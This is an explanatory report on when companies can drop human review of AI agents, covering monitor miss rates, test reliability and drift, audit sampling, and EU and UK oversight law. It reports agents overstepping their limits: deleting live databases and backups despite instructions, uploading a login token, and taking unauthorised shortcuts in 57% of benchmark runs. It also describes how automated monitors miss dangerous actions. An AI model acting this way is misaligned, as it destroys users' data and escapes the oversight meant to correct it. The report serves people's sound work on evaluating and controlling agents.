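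Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR says it did neither and that the conclusions did not change. The review also concerns catastrophic harm rather than ordinary errors such as a misdirected payment, and it does not cover auto mode's error rates. It is still relevant to an ordinary company because a developer's public evidence, which is all that customers see, can make a monitoring system look stronger than it is.

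Outside evaluators may soon be able to say more. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The October review did not draw on that access.

A company can do some of this checking itself by planting known errors, as it could for its human reviewers. If the invoice company sends 100 dangerous payments through a copy of its system and the automated reviewer misses 17, the company knows the miss rate to within about seven percentage points by the end of the day. One planted payment each morning would also show whether the reviewer is running at all. Reading a sample of the actions the reviewer allowed is a much slower way to find misses. If the reviewer lets through two dangerous actions among 11,942, an auditor who reads 50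 of the allowed actions a day will come across one about every 119 days.

People have to prepare those cases, or at least decide what counts as an error. If the same model writes the test payments, the test may leave out the errors that the model cannot recognise.

### Where Anthropic still wants a person

Anthropic does not present auto mode as a complete replacement for human reviewers. When it published the 17% miss rate, it wrote that auto mode would be a clear improvement for users who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who approved every action carefully. In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

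The advice makes sense if the person catches errors that the software misses. Suppose the software misses 17% of dangerous actions and a person then checks everything it allowed. If the person catches 60% of the remaining dangerous actions, the combined miss rate falls to about 7%. If the person does only as well as Anthropic's testers did on the commands that auto mode missed, the rate falls only to about 16%, which would hardly justify adding the person.

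The invoice company can improve those odds by giving the person different information. For payments above €20,000, the reviewer could open the original invoice and phone the supplier on a number from the register, even when the software has approved the payment. The supplier can confirm the account number, which neither the agent nor its automated reviewer could check independently.

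## Does an agent that passed its tests go on behaving as intended?

Tests show how an agent behaved when it was tested. Before a company cuts back on review, it also needs to know whether the agent will keep complying. Agents can drift out of compliance because their behaviour changes after approval, or because the company's requirements change while the agent stays the same.

Plumb reports that in VentureBeat's August 2026 survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before deployment had seen an agent or other AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. In the earlier survey that Machine Learning Times republished, the equivalent figure was 50%, and a quarter had seen it happen more than once. Different people answered each survey, so the rate may not have risen.

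The 61% is a share of organisations, so it is a poor guide to how often a single agent fails. A company that launches 18 AI features in a year, each with a 5% chance of such a failure, has a 60% chance of seeing at least one. The figure also includes failures not caused by drift. Some agents had the fault all along and the tests missed it, and others passed by chance.

### Luck on the day of the test

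An agent can succeed at a task once and fail the next time, even if nothing has changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of computer tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% every time. It solved the other 42% or so in some attempts and not in others, so a single test of any of those tasks could have shown either result.

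In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in a set of research and customer-service tasks. They scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times in five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results, lists average scores from 0.55 to 0.87. Accuracy had risen much faster than reliability over two years of model releases, though none of the models is newer than mid-2026.

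The agents were better at repeating the same kinds of action than at repeating them in the same order. If the invoice agent reads the goods receipt after paying, it has broken the rule even though the log contains all the right actions.

The invoice company should therefore repeat each test case, as StrongDM does. An agent that handles a certain kind of invoice correctly 90% of the time will usually pass a single test but has only a 35% chance of passing ten in a row.

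### What can change after approval

| What changes | Example at the invoice company | Would the company know? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The vendor updates the model behind the agent | Only if the vendor announces it |
| The prompt or a tool | A new bank connection writes dates differently | Yes, if staff log every change |
| The cases | A supplier starts sending credit notes | Only if someone looks at what comes in |
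| The rules | New suppliers now need a second check | Yes, but someone has to update the agent |

A newer model may be better on average and still fail some cases that the old one got right. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document answers a search query. It defined a regression as a case where the old model agreed with a human judge and the new one did not. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5, the regression rate was 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another. The result suggests that a company has to test an upgrade with its own prompt, although these models were not acting as agents.

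Changes can also break the output format that other software expects. In a small manual check of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found one that wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python and another that wrapped its answers in extra data. A payment program might reject or misread such output.

*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, gives some evidence on how often this happens during development. It describes a four-month pilot with 18 engineers and 14 recorded configuration changes, in which automated tests raised 23 alerts about possible regressions. Somebody had to sort these into eight genuine regressions (about one every two weeks), 12 borderline cases and three false alarms.

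*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple way to find the cases that need attention after an update. If *g*ₜ(*x*) is the decision that version *t* makes on request *x*, the drift between two versions is

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)].

The invoice company could run 1,000 old invoices through both versions. If the two versions decide 40 of them differently, *D* is 4%, and a clerk can read those 40 in two hours. *D* doesn't count cases where both versions decide to pay but choose different amounts, so the company should compare the amounts as well.

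Some of the 40 may differ only by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing a model with itself first. In a study Kaplan cites, the same version of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions, and the same version of GPT-4 to 7.0%. If the old invoice agent gives different results on 3% of invoices when run twice, a *D* of 4% is weak evidence that the update changed anything.

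### Changes that nobody announces

A vendor can update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

A model's behavior may change even when the user has chosen a fixed, dated version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran an identical experiment on one dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. A strong effect in May was absent from all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, which is an inference from a single case. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one part of the bias it measured in another fixed-version model halved between June and August,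 while a related part stayed the same. An overall score could have hidden this change.

A company can also cause drift by changing a setting. Kaplan retrained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Kaplan created this drift on purpose, in a model that only answered questions. But a company that tests an agent with full reasoning and later reduces the reasoning to save money is using a set-up it has never tested.

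New kinds of cases can expose a fault that an agent had from the start. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut the agent had no authority to take. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email also searched a manager's mailbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks but overstepped its authority in 57% of runs.

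Each model's rate of overstepping hardly varied when the researchers repeated the runs, so the behavior was consistent. A test with no tempting shortcut would have missed it. The 57% rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, because the researchers designed every task to tempt the agent to overstep.

### One working agent over five months

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) follows an agent that interviews job applicants by video for micro1, a recruitment firm. From March to August 2026, people scored 2,611 of its interviews in 14 batches.

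The agent improved overall, but critical failures, such as lost sessions or audio badly out of sync with the video, rose from 2.8% of interviews to 6.3% in early May before falling to 2.5% by August. The rise followed a large update on 12 April, after which conversations were also better structured. A company tracking only the average score would have seen an improvement. Some of the critical failures may have been faults in the recordings.

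The largest single shift in the quality score, an improvement, came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last update to the live agent. Nothing in the firm's records explains it. Zhang and Esposito suggest that someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the vendor may have updated the model, or the mix of interviews may have changed. A firm that retested only after its own updates would not have tested the agent then.

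They estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer tell whether quality had shifted by as much as it did around the April update. Because there were so few batches, the true time could be anywhere from one to 21 weeks.

Differences between reviewers also made the agent appear to drift. One reviewer was much stricter than a colleague on the general quality score but flagged critical failures in only 2.0% of interviews, compared with the colleague's 5.0%. When this reviewer joined in May, the raw scores levelled off although the agent was still improving. An accounts department that changes auditors could likewise mistake a difference between auditors for a change in its agent. It can check by having two auditors read some of the same invoices.

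The study also gives a reason to have people judge the work as a whole. While the firm was testing a new version before release, reviewers' overall rating fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, but the scores on their nine-part checklist barely moved. The reviewers had noticed something the checklist did not cover. That version never reached applicants, but software that applied only the checklist would probably have passed it.

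The firm got new results about every two weeks but updated the live agent only three times in five months, so a fault could remain in the agent after it was found.

### When agents destroyed data

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. The count cannot give a failure rate because nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble. Individual cases are more useful because they show which safeguard was missing.

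In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Rabanser and colleagues note that its instructions forbade this, but the agent still had the access to do it, and no reviewer stopped the command. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion whether or not the agent followed its instructions. Requiring a person to approve each action could also have prevented it, if that person read the request. A separate backup would have limited the loss.

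According to Anthropic's internal log, an agent uploaded an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. A backup can't undo that, so the engineer has to cancel the token or keep it out of the agent's reach in the first place. In another case, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. The session was in auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's commands, and Anthropic reports that the software flagged these before they ran. The agent evidently had access to far more than its own work, and limiting it to jobs it had started would also have protected the others.

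In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent deleted the live database of a start-up called PocketOS. According to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the database, and deleted the backups as well. *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026) describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the loss was temporary.

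The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching live would have had almost no time to react. Requiring approval before the command ran might have prevented it. Keeping the key out of the code and storing a backup that the key could not delete would have been more dependable.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test copy. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the developer had given the agent unrestricted permissions and that backups saved only part of the data. A reviewer could have caught the mistake if the approval request had shown which database the command would change. Giving the agent access only to the test copy would have prevented the loss.

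Early reports of such incidents can be wrong. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware repeated a Swedish newspaper's story that an agent had erased a finished television season (*Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). The broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error, and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the company denied an agent was responsible. A working backup would have saved the season whether a person or an agent deleted it.

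These agents had enough access to do serious damage by mistake, and eventually they did. This didn't require their behavior to drift. The invoice company can reduce the same risk without a reviewer by not letting its agent delete the ledger's backups.

### What a clean audit proves

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake, but the invoice agent must still be able to make payments. The company can audit a random sample of finished action flows to find out how often the agent gets payments wrong.

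The 3/*n* limit for test runs without a failure applies to clean audits too. If the agent mishandles a share *p* of invoices, the chance that *n* randomly chosen flows are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean invoices, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1%, or 10 bad invoices a day.

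This assumes that the auditor notices every fault. If the auditor notices only a share *c*, the chance of finding a fault in a flow falls from *p* to *p* × *c*, and the limit becomes 3/(*n* × *c*). In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who checked an agent's code resolved 39% of its hidden defects. An invoice auditor who noticed 39% of faults and found none in 300 flows could rule out only fault rates above 2.6%, or 26 bad invoices a day.

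| Flows audited, none faulty | Auditor's time at three minutes each | Highest plausible fault rate, perfect auditor | Highest plausible fault rate, auditor who notices 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 hours | 6% | 15% |
| 300 | 15 hours | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 150 hours | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 hours | 0.01% | 0.026% |

A small sample can easily mislead, as the interviewing agent's last batch shows. The batch was incomplete, with 35 interviews and no critical failures, and the firm's own summary gave the failure rate as zero. But 35 interviews without a critical failure rule out only rates above roughly 8%. If the rate had stayed at the 2.5% that Zhang and Esposito estimated two weeks earlier, a batch of this size would still have had a 41% chance of containing no failures.

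### When to start the count again

The formula treats *p* as a constant. A new model, prompt, tool or rule may change the agent's fault rate, and flows from before the change don't measure the new rate.

Suppose the company has audited 300 flows without finding a fault, 250 of them before a model update and 50 after it. Only the last 50 came from the agent it now uses, so the upper limit on that agent's fault rate is 6%, not the 1% that all 300 would give. If the update had raised the fault rate to 2%, there would still be a 36% chance of finding no faults in those 50. If the company counted all 300, it would then believe the rate was below 1% when it was 2%.

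*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a company suspend its agent whenever the vendor releases a new version of the model, and bring it back only after it passes a new validation. In the meantime, the invoice company would have to match 1,000 invoices a day by hand, which is 50 hours of work a day at three minutes each. It would be much cheaper to keep the old version running until the new one passes, if the vendor allows that.

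If the company restarted the count after every small edit, it would have almost no evidence. A reasonable compromise is to rerun the agent on old invoices after a minor change and restart the count only for the kinds of invoice on which its decisions differ. For example, after adding a rule for foreign suppliers, the company could keep its evidence on domestic ones if the agent's decisions on their invoices stayed the same.

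When a change is unannounced, the company doesn't know when to restart its count of audits, so old audits should expire. If it audits 50 flows every working day and discards results after five weeks, it has at most 1,250 to rely on. Even if all of them are clean and the auditor is perfect, they can rule out only fault rates above 0.24%, and that rate would mean more than two bad invoices a day. An auditor who notices 39% of faults could rule out only rates above 0.6%. Five weeks is an estimate for one interviewing agent, but any expiry date limits how low a fault rate a given amount of auditing can rule out.

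### Faults too rare to sample

Suppose one invoice in 100,000 is a forgery that leads the agent to pay €200,000 to a criminal. The company would lose that sum about once every 100 working days, or €2,000 a day on average. An auditor who reads 50 random flows a day would come across such a payment about once every 2,000 working days, or eight years, and the company would make about 20 of them in that time.

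Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean flows. A perfect auditor spending three minutes on each would need 15,000 hours, at a cost of €600,000, and most of the evidence would be out of date before the audit was finished.

The problem is more extreme in aviation, where Rabanser and colleagues cite a US target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating that rate by observation alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The researchers leave safety scores out of their overall reliability average because an agent that is safe 99% of the time can still do catastrophic harm in the other 1%.

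The invoice company should therefore not rely on a random sample to find its most serious faults. A person needs about an hour a day to check every payment above €20,000 before it goes out. The company can also plant forged invoices to test whether the agent would pay one, though this does not show how often criminals will submit them.

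## Do law and accountability require a human reviewer?

The law may require a company to keep people involved even if its agent passes every audit. In the EU and the UK, that requirement depends mainly on what the agent decides and whom the decision affects. Neither has a general rule that a person must approve each of an agent's actions, but both are much stricter about an agent that rejects job applicants than about one that pays suppliers.

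### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products such as medical devices. Others are high-risk because of their purpose. The areas concerned include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. In employment, the Act lists software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates.

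The EU AI Act classifies an agent by its use, not its autonomy. An agent that only ranks applicants for a recruiter is high-risk, while a coding agent that works alone overnight on an online shop normally is not. The Act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, such as spotting duplicate applications, but never systems that profile people.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the rule on human oversight, covers the design of high-risk systems. The people who oversee a system must be able to:

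- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires approval of individual results in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing and border control. Since legislators wrote an approval rule for one kind of system, it is hard to argue that the rest of the article implies one.

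Article 14 still requires some human oversight of a high-risk agent. People must be able to oversee it effectively while it is in use, so a yearly audit would not be enough. A stop button would not help much with an agent that finishes in seconds, like the one that deleted PocketOS's database. An employer could hold its agent's rejection letters until the evening to give a recruiter time to reverse any of the rejections.

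The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Organisations must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and organisations must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them.

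None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with high-risk purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from these duties unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last long. An employer that replaced the model behind its recruiting agent in 2028 would have to work out whether the change was significant.

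### Decisions made without a person

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

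Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, notes that the EU's highest court treats this right as a prohibition in principle, so a company cannot wait for someone to object. The court took that view in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, where it also held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's ranking of applicants could count as the decision even if a recruiter formally makes the final choice.

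Article 22 still applies as written, but the EU may change it. The European Commission proposed clarifying that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. Barczentewicz, who favours lighter rules, reports that member states' May draft moved this clarification from the binding text to the explanatory notes. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on the wider package on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament settles its own position.

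Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the UK replaced its general prohibition on automated decisions with a more permissive system, in force since 5 February 2026. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, an organisation can usually let software alone make a significant decision about someone. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply when the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

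In most cases, UK law requires a person to be available after the decision to anyone who asks, while the default in EU law is that a person should take part before the decision takes effect.

### When human involvement is more than a formality

The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must understand the system, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. This review must happen for every decision, before the decision affects the person.

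In one of the ICO's examples, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late. The HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning, so a human is meaningfully involved in the decision.

The guidance excludes several arrangements that a company might call human oversight. Designing the system does not count, because that happens long before any decision about a particular person. Spot checks do not count either, because nobody looks at the decisions outside the sample. This is a problem for companies that call people in only for exceptions. If an employer's agent handles routine rejections alone and passes the hard cases to a recruiter, every routine rejection is solely automated.

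The ICO's draft impact assessment for the guidance (ICO, 2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Even a reviewer who meets all the criteria may miss errors, as many reviewers did in the experiments on agents.

### Guidance written for agents

Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI asks organisations to decide in advance which actions need human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the framework alongside other countries' rules. It also reports that Singapore's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends running the kill switch on a separate system that the agent cannot tamper with. A stop button of the kind Article 14 requires would need similar protection.

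A framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, calls for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" over highly autonomous systems. Like most of Article 14, these measures let people stop a system but don't require them to approve each step.

People cannot approve every action in long and complex tasks, so Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend combining approval at set points, live monitoring, batch review and oversight by other AI systems. They also recommend requiring fewer approvals as an agent proves reliable.

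US standards work on agents has so far concentrated on security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that ran the January consultation, has also published work on testing whether attackers can hijack agents. NIST's general framework for managing AI risk is voluntary and encourages organisations to make systems explainable. None of this work requires a company to employ a reviewer.

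FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk in its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025. It suggests that firms consider where to put a person in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The report creates no new obligations, but existing rules require firms to supervise their business whether an employee or an agent does the work.

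### Who answers for work nobody reviewed?

Even where the law does not require a reviewer, a company may want one so that somebody can answer for the agent's work. Stanford Law School's essay on StrongDM's software factory argues that unreviewed software upsets the usual way of assigning responsibility, which assumes that somebody looked at the work. If an access system fails because of an error in code that nobody read, the blame could fall on the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the AI model or the company that sold the product.

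The essay identifies two further problems. The first is that a customer who asks how the software was built may get a truthful answer and still be unable to judge it, because the industry has no standard for what "satisfaction" score is good enough. The second is that contracts still use disclaimers written for software that people built and checked. A confident vendor could offer a warranty based on its test results, but insurers have no category for pricing that risk.

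These are good reasons to expect disputes over who pays, but weaker reasons to bring back the reviewer, since the same disclaimers protected vendors when engineers read every line. Liability also does not always depend on review. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, makes software manufacturers liable for certain harm that defects cause to individuals, whether or not anyone read the code. It does not cover a business customer's losses, so most of StrongDM's customers would still depend on their contracts.

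A company can also answer for its agent through the way it designs the workflow, the limits it sets and the records it keeps. At the invoice company, the finance director could sign off the payment caps, the rules for changing the supplier register and the audit plan. If a €15,000 payment then went to the wrong account, the company could see from its records which rule had let it through and who had approved that rule. The company would bear the loss, and the finance director would answer for approving the rule, which is fairer than blaming a clerk who had ten seconds to look at the payment.

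Assigning responsibility becomes harder when several organisations run parts of the same workflow. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues would make whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for stopping the agent and reversing the effects of its actions. They acknowledge that methods for assigning responsibility for agents' failures and for pricing insurance against them are still at an early stage.

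Records may also not explain a decision. A log can show that an agent read and rejected an application, but not why. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the main elements of the decision. An employer therefore needs someone who understands the decision well enough to explain it, even if that person did not approve it.

### The reviewer who takes the blame

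Adding a reviewer can make accountability worse, because that person may become one of the "moral crumple zones" that Passi and Singh warn about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term and developed it in a 2019 paper, *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver in a crash, but in Elish's account the human operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by taking the blame.

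One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a control room light led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the design of the control room had misled them.

The same thing could happen to a clerk who approves 3,000 of the invoice agent's actions a day. If she lets a forged invoice through, the log records her name beside the payment, but not that her manager gave her ten seconds for each request or that her screen left out the account number in the supplier register. The company can say that a person approved the payment, and people might never ask who designed her job.

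Elish's argument supports giving reviewers real control rather than removing them. It is fair to hold the clerk responsible if she had the evidence and enough time to read it, and could refuse a payment without being punished for slowing the queue. Article 26 and the ICO's guidance make the organisation responsible for some of these conditions by requiring reviewers to have suitable training and authority. But Article 26 sets no maximum workload, so an employer could appoint a well-trained overseer and still give her far too much to review.

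### Paying invoices

Paying suppliers is not a high-risk purpose under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 will not cover the invoice agent even after 2027. Article 22 of the GDPR and its UK counterpart protect people, so they do not apply to decisions about companies.

Some suppliers are people, though, such as a self-employed carpenter. The ICO distinguishes between evaluating someone's personal information and applying a simple rule that a person has already set. It gives the example of a business that decides which payment cards to accept and has software reject the rest. An agent that pays the carpenter when his invoice, the purchase order and the goods receipt agree is doing something similar.

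It would be different if the agent withheld €8,400 because it judged the carpenter likely to commit fraud. That would be a decision about him, and it could significantly affect him. The ICO says the same of an automated freeze on someone's bank account. The company should have a person review such a case before the agent refuses payment.

These laws would still let the agent send €200,000 to a corporate supplier without human approval, because they focus on harm to people, not on the company's own losses. The company's bank, auditor or insurer may require a second approver for a payment that large. If none does, the company has to decide whether review is worth the cost.

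### Screening job applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and an agent proposes to reject 900 of them. The employer could involve a recruiter in several ways. The last column applies the ICO's draft criteria:

| What the recruiter does | Time needed | Is the rejection solely automated? |
|---|---|---|
| Spends five minutes on each proposed rejection and can overrule it | 75 hours | No |
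| Approves each rejection in ten seconds | 2.5 hours | Almost certainly |
| Reads one application in 20 before the letters go out | Under 4 hours | Yes, for the other 855 |
| Reviews only the rejections that applicants challenge | 15 hours, for 45 challenges at 20 minutes each | Yes, until someone challenges it |

In the UK, the employer could generally use any of these arrangements, as long as it provides the four safeguards wherever rejections are solely automated. Sensitive data could limit this choice, because applicants often mention a disability or illness to explain a gap in their work history. If the agent relies on that information even in part, the employer needs the applicant's explicit consent or another narrow legal ground to leave the decision to software. The law firm Dechert reports that the ICO has called on businesses to review their use of automated decisions in recruitment.

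In the EU, the last three arrangements would need one of Article 22's exceptions. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. An employer with 900 proposed rejections, which one recruiter could read in about two weeks, would find it much harder to argue that automation is necessary.

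From December 2027, the AI Act's duties will apply as well, unless the agent was already on the market and its design has not changed significantly. The employer may satisfy the Act by having a trained recruiter monitor the agent, with the power to stop or overrule it. But the employer could still break Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody considered an applicant's case before the agent rejected her.
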